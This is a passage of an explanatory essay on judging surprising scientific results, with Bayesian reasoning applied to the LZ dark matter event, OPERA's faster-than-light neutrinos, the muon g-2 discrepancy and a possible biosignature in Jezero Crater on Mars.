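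Inelastic dark matter should strike more often around June, when the Earth moves fastest through our galaxy's dark matter. The physicist Neal Weiner found the date of the event notable for this reason. The date is weak support, since background events with no preferred season would fall in the six months around June half the time.

Some of these authors do not believe in the signal. In *A closer look at the LZ 248 keV event*, Chauhan, Sahasrabuddhe and Sen (2026) write that the observation is not evidence for dark matter, but still ask whether cosmic rays could have accelerated a light dark matter particle enough to produce it. For the interaction they examined, the event would require an energy scale so low that their method of calculation no longer applies.

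This rush seems better directed than the one in 2016, because many of the papers propose or apply tests. Several teams checked whether dark matter of the right kind would collect in the Sun and produce neutrinos that existing detectors should have seen. In *Nuclear interference versus dark sector excitation*, Khan, Capozziello and colleagues (2026) worked out how an argon detector could distinguish two explanations. If the collision lifted a dark matter particle of 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) into a heavier state, the characteristic energy should be only about 8% higher in argon than in xenon. If the event's energy reflects the structure of the xenon nucleus, the corresponding energy in argon should be 63% to 101% higher.

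### How much should 2.6 sigma change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule needs to know how much more probable the result is if the new hypothesis is true. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and it multiplies the odds on the hypothesis. For the LZ event it depends on which kind of dark matter one has in mind, but there is a useful upper limit. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger showed in 2001 that for a p-value below about 0.37, and for a broad class of rival hypotheses, the Bayes factor is at most

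1 / (−e × p × ln p),

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.005, ln p is −5.30, so the limit is 1 / (2.718 × 0.005 × 5.30), or about 14.

The limit of 14 is far below the factor of nearly 600 in the earlier example of proposed particles, but that factor was for a result of 3 sigma *or more*, which includes the much stronger results that real particles often give. For a result of exactly 3 sigma, the factor in that example would be about 60. A hypothesis tailored to the LZ event could also exceed the limit of 14, but it would deserve a lower starting probability.

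A sceptic might have started with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that LZ would see dark matter in these data. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 999 by 14 gives a credence of at most 1.4%. An optimist who started at 1 in 20, or odds of 1 to 19, could reach at most 42%. Neither should believe that LZ has seen dark matter, though they should still disagree about how likely it is.

They can still agree about what to do next, because LZ already has more than 700 further days of data, which are blinded so that nobody has yet looked at the relevant part. Suppose that over 700 days dark matter would cause about 3.2 such events on average, or one every 220 days, and known backgrounds would cause 0.034. The table shows the credences that would follow.

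| | Started at 1 in 1,000 | Started at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| After the June 2023 event, at most | 1.4% | 42% |
| Then no similar event in 700 days | 0.06% | 3% |
| Then one | 5% | 74% |
| Then two | 84% | 99.6% |

The rate is a guess from a single event, so the real changes would probably be smaller. But the table shows why both should want the data analysed. The sceptic thinks there is only about a 1% chance of two or more further events, but two would move her from thinking the hypothesis very unlikely to thinking it probable. The optimist expects to learn much more, since his credence could easily end up near 100% or near 3%. The collaboration has already paid to collect the data, so this is also a cheap test in Peirce's sense.

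### An untested tail

All of this relies on the estimate of 0.0106 background events. In October 2026, Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP argued in *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* that the published information does not establish this estimate, though they do not say that it is wrong.

LZ reports that the timing of the light cannot settle whether this event was a nuclear or an electron recoil, because its pattern is compatible with both. The case against an electron recoil is therefore that one should almost never produce so few electrons. An electron recoil of this energy frees on average about 1,240 electrons that reach the top of the tank, but the detector recorded about 269. To land in the region LZ searched, an electron recoil would have to yield no more than 409, about 4.1 standard deviations below the average.

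The probability of a fluctuation that large depends on the exact shape of the distribution far from its centre. It is about 1 in 7.6 million in the computer model that LZ released, where the distribution is lopsided, with a thin tail on the low side. An ordinary bell curve with the same average and width would give about 1 in 40,000. Electron recoils alone would then contribute about 0.03 events, nearly three times LZ's figure for all backgrounds. The bell curve has some support, because in LZ's first dark matter search, which used different settings, a distribution without the lopsidedness fitted the calibration data best.

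Calibration data arguably rule out a symmetrical curve here, so Bandyopadhyay and colleagues constructed distributions that are much harder to tell apart from LZ's model. They have exactly the same average, width and lopsidedness, and the points below which 10%, 50% and 90% of recoils fall differ by about 1% at most. Their tails still differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The table shows how far those three points have to shift for electron recoils to matter.

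| Largest shift in the three points | Expected electron recoils that look like the event |
|---|---|
| None (LZ's released model) | 0.0002 |
| 0.14% | 0.001, a tenth of LZ's total background |
| 0.47% | 0.0106, equal to LZ's total background |
| 1.10% | 0.1 |

In the last row, one such event would turn up in about one experiment in ten.

LZ had anticipated part of this objection. In its paper, the collaboration acknowledges an uncertainty in the tail for xenon-124 and a similar decay of iodine-125, which it left out of the statistical analysis. It also notes that no events lie between the unexplained one and the bulk of the electron recoils, where a heavy tail might be expected to produce some. The empty gap would be a good answer if the tail had to be very heavy, but Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that even the heaviest tail they tabulate would put only 0.69 events there on average,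 leaving it empty about half the time.

They acknowledge that their distributions are mathematical constructions and that nobody has shown xenon behaves like any of them. LZ may also have unpublished calibration data that rule them out. They could not work out how a heavier tail would change the 2.6 sigma, because that requires unpublished details of LZ's analysis. But they have shown that the published calibration is compatible with a much larger background. That is a good reason to be less sure of the 0.0106, though not to replace it with a particular larger number.

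### What would settle it

The most direct test is to measure the tail. LZ would expose its detector to a radioactive source and record how often electron recoils of about the right energy yield very few electrons, down to a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The main calibration data stop at 500 units of detected light, just short of the event's 540. A smaller calibration could test the heavier tails. About 3,000 calibration events near the right energy would distinguish, at 3 sigma, LZ's model from one in which electron recoils equal the whole quoted background. Testing a tail that reaches only a tenth of that background would take about 29,000. LZ could also publish its individual events and its efficiency at detecting electron recoils, so that outsiders could repeat the calculations without new measurements.

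More search data will help less if nobody measures the tail. If the true background is ten times LZ's figure, 700 more days should contain about 0.34 background events instead of 0.034. Two further events would then multiply the odds on dark matter by about 4.5 instead of nearly 400. The sceptic's probability for dark matter would rise from 1.4% to about 6%, rather than to 84%.

Two other large experiments, XENONnT in Italy and PandaX-4T in China, could search for similar events, which would be a good check on faults peculiar to LZ. But both also use liquid xenon, so they might record the same false signal if electron recoils in xenon have a heavier tail than physicists assumed. A detector using argon would be a more independent check.

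The order of the work also matters, because if LZ measures the tail before it opens the blinded data, nobody can suspect the collaboration of adjusting the background to suit what it found. The blinded data will not degrade in the meantime, and a few months' delay is a much smaller problem than having to argue afterwards about what two more events mean.

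## Strong discrepancies that were not new physics: fast neutrinos and the muon

If LZ's blinded data contain two more events like the one from June 2023, chance will be an unlikely explanation, but physicists will still have to decide whether dark matter or an underestimated background caused them. Higher significance would not settle that question. In 2011 a 6-sigma measurement appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. By 2023 the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, differed from the accepted prediction by about 5 sigma. Both results passed the usual threshold for a discovery. The neutrino result came from a badly connected cable, and the muon discrepancy probably came from a prediction that was too low.

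### The Duhem problem

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction from a theory, a physicist also has to assume that the instruments work as designed, that nothing else is disturbing them and that the calculation is right. If the observation conflicts with the prediction, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic alone does not determine which, a difficulty known as the Duhem problem.

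Astronomers faced two such discrepancies in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. He tried the same explanation for the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but only general relativity resolved it.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is ill from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each piece. Modern experimenters are somewhat better off because they can often check a clock or a cable separately, though they first have to think of checking it.

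### Neutrinos that arrived early

Physicists built the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy to detect neutrinos changing from one type to another on their way from CERN. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through rock almost freely. The team also timed their trip. Light would cover the 731 kilometres in about 2.44 milliseconds, and neutrinos should take almost exactly as long.

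Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, reported that some 16,000 neutrinos had arrived on average 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the systematic uncertainty, which covers possible errors in the apparatus and the analysis, was 7.4. The combined uncertainty is √(6.9² + 7.4²), or 10.1 nanoseconds, which makes the discrepancy 60.7 / 10.1, or 6.0 sigma. Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, far less than the 18 metres light travels in 60.7 nanoseconds. The team deliberately offered no interpretation and said it would keep looking for unknown errors.

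There were good reasons to suspect an error. In 1987 detectors had recorded neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away. If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by OPERA's margin, they would have arrived about four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. The supernova neutrinos carried roughly a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so theorists could still reconcile the two observations by supposing that the excess speed falls steeply at low energies.

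Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon found a more direct test. Neutrinos that fast should lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticle), so the beam should have reached Italy with few of its most energetic neutrinos left. Data already collected by ICARUS, a neighbouring detector that received the same beam, showed no such loss.

Bayes' rule shows why a 6 sigma result was not enough to justify believing in fast neutrinos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist starts with a credence of one in a million that neutrinos travel faster than light by about this much, and one in a thousand that an unnoticed fault would make them appear to do so. After the announcement, her credence in fast neutrinos rises to about one in a thousand, so she should take a real interest in the result but not believe that neutrinos travel faster than light.

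More data of the same kind would hardly have changed this. With ten times as many neutrinos, OPERA's significance would have risen from 6.0 to 7.9 sigma, because the statistical uncertainty would have shrunk and the fault would have remained. In his proposal for a sliding scale of thresholds, Louis Lyons suggested more than 8 sigma for faster-than-light neutrinos. A threshold that high might have delayed the announcement, but it would not have exposed the fault.

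### The cable

CERN's usual beam pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, far longer than the effect of about 60 nanoseconds, so the team could not tell when any particular neutrino had set out and instead compared the timing of thousands of neutrinos with the shape of the pulses. To rule out an error in this comparison, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long in October and November 2011. OPERA caught 20 neutrinos, could match each to its pulse, and again found them early by about the same amount. But the new test used the same underground clock as the old one.

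That clock took its time from a GPS receiver on the surface through an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre. The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007 with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond. When they measured it again in December 2011, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer. By February they had traced the change to an improperly connected cable. Less light reached the electronics, which took longer to respond, so the clock ran late and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

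They also found that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which made some neutrinos seem to arrive up to 74 nanoseconds late. The two faults partly cancelled. Adam and colleagues later reported that, with both corrected, the neutrinos in the original data arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

Independent evidence also pointed to a timing error. Cosmic-ray muons that had crossed both OPERA and another Gran Sasso detector, LVD, showed that OPERA's clock had been off by about 73 nanoseconds since 2008. In March 2012, ICARUS, which had its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos it had detected from the short pulses had travelled at the speed of light. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* says that four experiments presented consistent results in June, after a further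 run in May.

If ICARUS, which used a separate clock, had found the same early arrival as OPERA, a sceptic would have needed two unrelated faults of the same size to explain both results. With the same invented numbers, the probability of that is about one in a million. This equals her starting credence in fast neutrinos, so she should have thought the two explanations about equally likely. Seven neutrinos timed with a separate clock could therefore be stronger evidence than another 100,000 timed with OPERA's.

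### Should the team have announced a result it doubted?

Sergio Bertolucci, CERN's research director, defended the announcement, saying it was normal procedure for a team that gets an unbelievable result and can find no error to ask others to look. The team had already spent months on checks, and OPERA could not independently confirm its own result. The announcement also led directly to the tests, since the short pulses that CERN arranged for OPERA gave ICARUS its seven neutrinos. Hahn and Strassmann had likewise published a correct result that they could hardly believe.

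Others thought the announcement premature. Some members of the collaboration refused to sign the September paper because they wanted more checks first. The physicist Matt Strassler wrote on his blog in February 2012 that CERN did not deserve its bad press but had unwisely exposed itself to it. Outsiders had little chance of finding the fault by reading the paper. The team found it by repeating a measurement they had last made in 2007.

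OPERA's paper was honest, since the collaboration reported a measurement and asked readers not to draw the obvious conclusion. It didn't need the special convention that keeps an advocate like Fleisher's Ellie from misleading people when she asserts a hypothesis she thinks is probably false. The publicity was less careful. CERN issued a press release and webcast the seminar, and OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, said that "the neutrino is still surprising us with its mysteries" right after warning that it was too early for interpretations.

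It seems right that the team published, but they should have measured the fibre again first. They did so during the winter shutdown, which was less than three months away. Waiting would have had a drawback, because rumours had already reached the press and an official account was better than gossip. In March 2012, after a no-confidence motion divided the collaboration, Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned. The detector was built to observe tau neutrinos appearing in the beam, and in 2015 the collaboration announced that it had done so at more than 5 sigma.

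### What the muon experiments measure

OPERA's fast-neutrino result came from a fault in the apparatus. Physicists spent two decades trying to explain the muon discrepancy, suspecting the apparatus, the prediction and the laws of physics in turn.

A muon behaves like a tiny bar magnet. Its g-factor, which relates the strength of the magnet to the muon's spin, would be exactly 2 if the muon were isolated from all other particles. But a muon constantly emits and reabsorbs short-lived particles, which raise g by about 0.1%. Physicists study the quantity a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00116592. They call it the muon's magnetic anomaly, though theory predicts most of it. Every kind of particle contributes to a, including any undiscovered ones, so a difference between the measured and calculated values could be a sign of new particles.

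To measure a, experimenters send muons around a magnetic ring about 14 metres across. If g were exactly 2, each muon's magnetic axis would turn at the same rate as its direction of travel. Because g is slightly larger, the axis gains about 12 degrees per lap. Muons decay into positrons, and the most energetic ones tend to fly off along the axis. The number of these positrons reaching detectors inside the ring therefore rises and falls about 229,000 times a second. Dividing this frequency by the strength of the magnetic field and multiplying by known constants gives a.

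Brookhaven National Laboratory reported a value for the muon's magnetic moment above the prediction in 2001. In 2013 physicists moved the experiment's ring to Fermilab, where an improved experiment took data from 2018 to 2023. Its first result, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 sigma above the prediction. The table gives the differences in units of 10⁻¹¹, and from 2021 on it uses the average of the Brookhaven and Fermilab measurements.

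| Measurement | Prediction | Difference | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, February 2001 | Of the time | 430 ± 160 | 2.6 |
| The same, late 2001 | Corrected for a sign error | 250 ± 160 | 1.6 |
| Brookhaven, final | 2020 | 279 ± 76 | 3.7 |
| Average, 2021 | 2020 | 251 ± 59 | 4.2 |
| Average, 2023 | 2020 | 249 ± 48 | Just over 5 |
| Average, 2025 | 2020 | 262 ± 45 | 5.8 |
| Average, 2025 | 2025 | 38 ± 63 | 0.6 |

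In late 2001 theorists found a sign error in an earlier calculation of one small contribution, and the conflict nearly disappeared for a while. It returned as the data and the other calculations improved. From Brookhaven's final result onwards, the difference between the measured value and the 2020 prediction hardly changed while the uncertainty shrank, so the significance rose to 5.8 sigma. The higher significance made chance a much less likely explanation, and Fermilab's agreement with Brookhaven made a measurement error less likely, but neither was evidence that the prediction was right.

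The last two rows use the same measurement. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reported Fermilab's final value and a world average with an uncertainty of 124 parts per billion, more than four times as precise as before. That average conflicts strongly with the consensus prediction in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020) but fits the one in the 2025 update (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025). The new prediction is less certain than the old one, but it would be within 1 sigma of the measured average even with the 2020 uncertainty.

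### Two ways to calculate the hard part

Theorists can calculate the effects of electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force very precisely. The effects of the strong force, which binds quarks into larger particles called hadrons, are harder to calculate. Most of the uncertainty comes from hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which a photon emitted by the muon briefly turns into quarks.

One way to calculate this contribution relies on experiments. When electrons and positrons collide and annihilate, they also make a photon that can turn into hadrons, so the rate at which this happens shows how strongly photons are linked to quarks. The contribution is

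(α² / 3π²) × ∫ K(s) R(s) ds / s.

Here s is the square of the collision energy, and R(s) is the rate at which collisions make hadrons divided by the rate at which they make muon pairs. α is about 1/137, and K(s) is a known function that shrinks as the energy grows. Low energies therefore contribute most, and nearly three quarters of the total comes from pairs of pions, the lightest hadrons. The 2020 prediction applied this method to data from several colliders.

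The other way is lattice QCD, which solves the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. The grid has to be large enough to contain low-energy particles, which spread out, and fine enough to resolve high-energy ones. Theorists repeat the calculation with several grid spacings and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026), which reports a related calculation, used six spacings, the finest about a twentieth of a proton's radius.

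Lattice results were at first about ten times less precise than those from collider data. The Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal (BMW) group started work in 2014 and published a competitive result in *Nature* in April 2021, on the same day that Fermilab announced its first measurement. BMW's value nearly removed the conflict. A single calculation was not a strong reason to discard decades of collider data, but other groups then got similar results. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, put the precision of the latest version at 0.45%.

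*Precision Muon Physics* (Gorringe, 2026) gives a lattice average of 7,132 ± 61 and a 2020 value from collider data of 6,931 ± 40, both in units of 10⁻¹¹. The difference of 201 accounts for nearly all of the 223-unit increase in the whole prediction between 2020 and 2025.

### The conflict moved

The two methods should give the same answer, but the averages above differ by 201 / √(61² + 40²), or about 2.8 sigma. The higher-order contribution that Beltran and colleagues calculated is 4.6 sigma from the value based on the older collider data. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* described the disagreement as a new puzzle created by solving the old one.

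The collider results also disagree with one another. Measurements of pion production in Italy and the United States had been diverging for years. In 2023 the CMD-3 detector in Novosibirsk, Siberia, measured a markedly higher rate than earlier experiments had, including some at the same collider. A higher rate raises the prediction and brings it closer to the lattice value. Because the collider results were so inconsistent, the 2025 update left them out.

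Physicists have examined CMD-3's result closely and found no mistake, and preliminary data from the collider's other detector seem to agree with it. But *Dispersive analysis of the π+π− production at the CMD3 experiment* (2026) treats the new measurement as the outlier and suggests that it contains an unknown systematic error. In November 2026 the BaBar collaboration in California published a new analysis of its data, *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026). It separates pions from muons by the angles at which they fly off, whereas the 2009 analysis identified each particle. In the units used above, the pion contribution at energies up to 1.4 GeV comes to 5,259, or 5,178 when combined with the 2009 result. The new method therefore gave a higher rate than the old one, which moves BaBar's result somewhat towards the lattice value.

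If pions are responsible for the whole difference of 201, most of the older experiments measured a rate about 4% too low. BaBar puts the uncertainty of its combined result at 0.8%. So either several teams badly underestimated their errors, or the lattice groups share a mistake, or something unknown affects the collider data. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) mentions new physics in the electron-positron data as a possibility. The disagreement among the colliders is evidence against this, because a new particle that alters pion production should do so in every experiment. BaBar and CMD-3 measure the rate in different ways, so a new particle might still affect them differently, but an overlooked experimental effect seems much more likely.

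The Duhem problem has therefore returned in a smaller form. Physicists are now fairly confident that the muon's magnetism fits known physics, but their confidence depends on preferring lattice calculations to the older data. They have reasons besides convenience, since several groups agree and some kept their results hidden from themselves until they finished the analysis. 4gravitons' *Why Solving the Muon Puzzle Doesn’t Solve the Puzzle* (2025), a post on a physics blog, says the remaining mystery is whether physicists estimate their confidence correctly. That question matters beyond the muon because every sigma depends on an estimate of the errors.

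### Was the pursuit worth it?

The Fermilab experiment cost the US government about $46 million, even though it reused Brookhaven's ring. Moving the ring cost roughly a tenth of what building a new one would have. Physicists from 37 institutions signed the final result. Theorists wrote many hundreds of papers on new particles that might explain the discrepancy, but most of those explanations are no longer needed.

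The work produced a measurement that any future theory of new particles will have to fit. It also led to better pion data and prompted lattice theorists to improve their methods until they could compete with the colliders. In August 2026 the collaboration used its data to set new limits on the muon's electric dipole moment, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Muon g-2 Experiment Places New Constraints on a Forbidden Property of Muons* (2026).

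The discrepancy was worth pursuing even if new particles were improbable. In 2001 the conflict was only 2.6 sigma, and later that year it fell to 1.6. But the fault had to lie in the measurement, the calculation or the accepted theory, and better work on any of them was valuable whatever it showed. The pursuit would look much worse if only theorists chasing new particles had responded. Instead, one group of physicists rebuilt the experiment while others calculated the hadronic part by a second method, which is close to what Thomas Chamberlin recommended.

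The second method arguably came late. BMW began thirteen years after Brookhaven's announcement, and for most of that time the prediction had no independent check comparable to Fermilab's check of the measurement. Earlier investment might have helped a little, but lattice theorists also had to wait for faster computers. Even the check of the measurement is incomplete, since Fermilab used Brookhaven's ring magnet. Physicists at Japan's J-PARC laboratory are preparing to repeat the measurement with slower muons in a much smaller magnet, which should avoid any error peculiar to the old ring.

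## Possible signs of life on Mars and K2-18b

Physicists could check the muon discrepancy by rebuilding the experiment and redoing the calculation, but checking is much harder when the evidence is a rock on another planet. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover, which had landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in 2021, found a rock with spots that microbes might have made more than three billion years ago. The rover drilled out a core, and in September 2025 NASA announced a "potential biosignature". The core is still on Mars, and nobody has approved a mission to fetch it.

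### A term that asks for more work

NASA defines a potential biosignature as a substance or structure that might have a biological origin but needs more data or study before anyone can conclude whether life was present. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025), which describes the rock, uses an older definition with the same meaning. Under that definition, the feature is consistent with a biological origin but could also have another, which compels researchers to "gather more data before reaching a conclusion".

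A "potential biosignature" resembles a drug regulator's "signal", since both justify checking and neither implies belief. But researchers don't all use "biosignature" in the same way. Gillen, Jeancolas and colleagues found in *The Call for a New Definition of Biosignature* that existing definitions conflict sharply over how much evidence is needed to establish one. A reader who overlooks the word "potential" may think that NASA has found a sign of life.

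### Cheyava Falls

The rock, which the team named Cheyava Falls, is about a metre long and lies in an ancient river valley that once fed a lake in the crater. It is mudstone, made of fine sediment that settled in water. The rover found two kinds of marking on it. "Poppy seeds" are dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across. "Leopard spots" are up to a millimetre across, with dark rims and paler centres.

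The specks and rims are rich in iron and phosphorus, in a ratio of about 3 to 2, which suggests the mineral vivianite. The centres of the leopard spots contain iron and sulphur, probably as greigite. Grains settling out of water might be concentrated in layers, but neither mineral is, so the team thinks both formed inside the mud after it was laid down. Both contain iron that has gained electrons, unlike the rusty iron that colours the rest of the rock.

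Organic carbon could have supplied those electrons, and the rover detected some. Of the targets the team compared, the one with the strongest organic signal also had the most vivianite and greigite, and its mud was the least red. A target across the valley had no detectable organic matter, the least of both minerals and the reddest mud. This pattern would be expected if organic matter had reacted with the iron, but it does not show whether microbes were involved.

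Microbes on Earth carry out such reactions to get energy. They pass electrons from organic matter to iron or sulphate, much as animals pass them to oxygen, and leave behind vivianite and iron sulphides. Iron usually yields more energy than sulphate, so microbes might have used up the iron at the centre of each spot and then turned to sulphate. That would explain why the sulphide lies inside a phosphate rim.

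Hurowitz and colleagues treated a non-biological origin as their null hypothesis, the explanation to keep unless the evidence counts against it. The table lists the routes they considered.

| Route without life | What it needs | What the rover found |
|---|---|---|
| Organic compounds react directly with iron | Suitable compounds, at 10–80 °C | Organic carbon, but of unknown kinds |
| Pyrite reacts with dissolved iron | Pyrite grains and acidic water | No sign of either |
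| Sulphide gas seeps in from magma | A hot source elsewhere | No such source on the rover's route |
| Organic matter reacts with sulphate | More than about 150 °C, or the reaction is extremely slow | No clear sign of heating |

The case for life therefore rests more on the greigite, an iron sulphide, than on the vivianite, an iron phosphate. Ordinary chemistry could have made the vivianite at low temperature if the right organic compounds were present, and such compounds can arrive on meteorites or form without life. The greigite is harder to explain without life, because the mud would have had to reach 150 °C, which would have required burying it about five kilometres deep. Michael Tice, a co-author, told Texas A&M (2025) that if the rocks were never hot, "we have to seriously consider the possibility" that something like bacteria made the spots.

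### Seven levels of confidence

Scientists have announced signs of life on Mars before. In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton reported a pattern in infrared light from Mars that he thought made plant life there "extremely likely". The pattern was actually caused by heavy hydrogen in Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 NASA scientists argued that ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica, held evidence of ancient microbes. Other researchers later found non-biological explanations for the meteorite's features, and most scientists now think they are probably not signs of life.

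Green, Hoehler and other NASA scientists thought that part of the trouble was treating the question as a choice between "life" and "not life", which made ALH84001 look like a false claim rather than useful progress. In *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth* (2021), they proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale, modelled partly on the Torino scale for asteroids. The table applies the CoLD scale's seven levels to Cheyava Falls.

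| Level | What scientists must do | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a possible signal | Spots, minerals and organic carbon |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | The spots are part of the rock |
| 3 | Make sure biology is possible there | Mud settled in water, in habitable conditions |
| 4 | Rule out non-biological causes | Not done |
| 5 | Find an additional independent signal | Might come from a returned core |
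| 6 | Rule out other hypotheses | Needs other teams to propose and test them |
| 7 | Confirm independently | May need evidence from elsewhere on Mars |

A finding can also move down the scale, for example if someone discovers contamination. Green and colleagues would place the 1996 claims about ALH84001 at level 3. Before Perseverance had collected anything, they predicted that its instruments could take a finding to level 3 and that samples returned to Earth could take it to level 6 or higher.

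NASA's 2025 announcement described the scale but did not give the rock a level. IFLScience, a news site, put it at level 1. The evidence arguably supports level 3, because Hurowitz and colleagues make a good case that the mud settled in habitable conditions. The choice between levels 1 and 3 does not change the next big task, which is to find out whether chemistry without life could have made the spots.

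### Explanations nobody has thought of

Level 4 requires scientists to show that "all known non-biological sources" of the signal are implausible. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues argue in *Confidence of Life Detection* that reaching this level can justify very high or very low confidence, depending on how thoroughly people have looked for such sources. Ruling out the known sources leaves little besides life if many teams have searched for decades, but it means almost nothing if hardly anyone has looked. They think research on how non-living processes imitate life is in its infancy, so most findings are closer to the second case.

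One of their examples comes from Greenland, where a team reported 3.7-billion-year-old stromatolites, layered structures built by microbes, in 2016. The team ruled out a non-biological origin, but two years later Abigail Allwood and four colleagues proposed one, in which heat and pressure had deformed ordinary layered rock. Allwood, Hurowitz and two of the others also co-wrote the Cheyava Falls paper, so its team included people who had found an explanation that others had missed.

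Bayes' rule shows how much an explanation nobody has thought of can matter. Suppose a geologist starts with a credence of 1% that microbes lived in this mud (the numbers here are invented). She thinks microbes would have left such spots half the time, and that the known non-biological processes had a 1% chance of making them. Her credence in life should rise to about 34%. If she also allows a 10% chance that some unknown process would have made the spots, it should rise only to about 4%. Nobody has a good way to choose between 10% and zero, and Vickers and colleagues doubt that anyone can responsibly put a number on it.

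Vickers and colleagues suggest borrowing the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates confidence from low to very high according to the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Soon after a discovery there may be no agreement to measure, and it would then be too early to say how sure we are. This seems to be the case for Cheyava Falls. A weakness of the approach is that experts can agree because they share a blind spot, and Vickers and colleagues concede that scientists may be too quick to infer life when they cannot think of another explanation.

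The order of the levels is another problem. In 2021, a workshop of astrobiologists replaced the ladder with five questions: Is the signal real? Have scientists identified it correctly? Could something other than life make it? Would life be likely to make it there? Does independent evidence agree? Many participants thought researchers need not answer them in order. A review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found the questions valuable but doubted that everyone would adopt any one scale. In 2023, Adrian Lenardic and colleagues objected that numbers cannot correct exaggerated words, such as "Earth 2.0" for a planet about which little is known.

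For these reasons, the scale is more useful as a list of work to do than as a measure of confidence. Green and colleagues offered it only as a starting point for discussion. A team at level 3 knows that it should look for non-biological causes, however likely it thinks life is.

### What a laboratory on Earth could add

Perseverance's X-ray instrument cannot recognise crystals smaller than about 0.04 to 0.06 millimetres, so the team inferred the minerals vivianite and greigite from the proportions of the elements and from colour. Another instrument detected organic carbon from how it scatters laser light, but this method does not show whether the particular compounds could have reacted with the iron without microbes.

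Laboratories could identify the crystals and compounds and measure isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Microbes that live on sulphate usually favour the lighter isotopes of sulphur, so the sulphide they make tends to contain less of the heavier ones. Some chemical reactions also sort isotopes, so no single measurement would be decisive, but several independent results could support the same conclusion. Further rover observations have not removed the need for the samples. In June 2026 scientists reported complex organic carbon from the crater, and Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, explained that it could come from life or ordinary chemistry and that only samples returned to Earth can settle which.

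Some of the work can be done without the core. Hurowitz and colleagues call for laboratory experiments, computer models and studies of similar rocks on Earth to investigate both biological and non-biological processes. Trying to make leopard spots in sterile mud would be the kind of inexpensive test Peirce favored, and success would greatly weaken the case for life. Failure would be weaker evidence, because an experiment lasting a few years might miss a reaction that takes thousands of years.

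### Attention without a funded test

NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to send a lander to Mars, where Perseverance would deliver its sample tubes. A rocket would have lifted the tubes into orbit around Mars for a European spacecraft to collect. The estimated cost rose to $11 billion, and the Trump administration asked Congress to cancel the programme. Congress ended its support in January 2026, according to *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* (Brown, 2026). Congress provided $110 million for future Mars missions but reserved none of it for returning the samples.

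A new NASA team will spend 2027 looking for cheaper ways to bring the tubes back (Smith, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, 2026). In November 2026 a Senate subcommittee supported the return, but told NASA to treat it as "a proving ground for human exploration" rather than a science mission in its own right (Smith, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026). The science might still benefit, as it did when surveyors found the magnetic stripes on the seafloor on a voyage that had nothing to do with continental drift. But people who want to practise for a crewed landing may choose a different date, design or site from people who want to study Cheyava Falls.

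Someone can refuse to spend $11 billion and still think the rock deserves study, because whether something is worth pursuing depends on its cost as well as its promise. The case for spending that much also shouldn't rest on one rock. By September 2025 the rover had collected 27 rock cores, which could answer many other questions about Mars, so the value of studying them doesn't depend mainly on the probability anyone assigns to life on Mars.

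The lack of a mission is no evidence about whether life made the spots, but it does affect what their official status means in practice. When European regulators confirm a drug safety signal, somebody has to discuss it within a set time, and Makena's provisional approval required a trial, though the trial finished late. Calling the spots a "potential biosignature" means that more data is needed, but it doesn't oblige anyone to collect it. The rock could keep that label for decades, and people may gradually get used to the idea of life on Mars without any new evidence for it.

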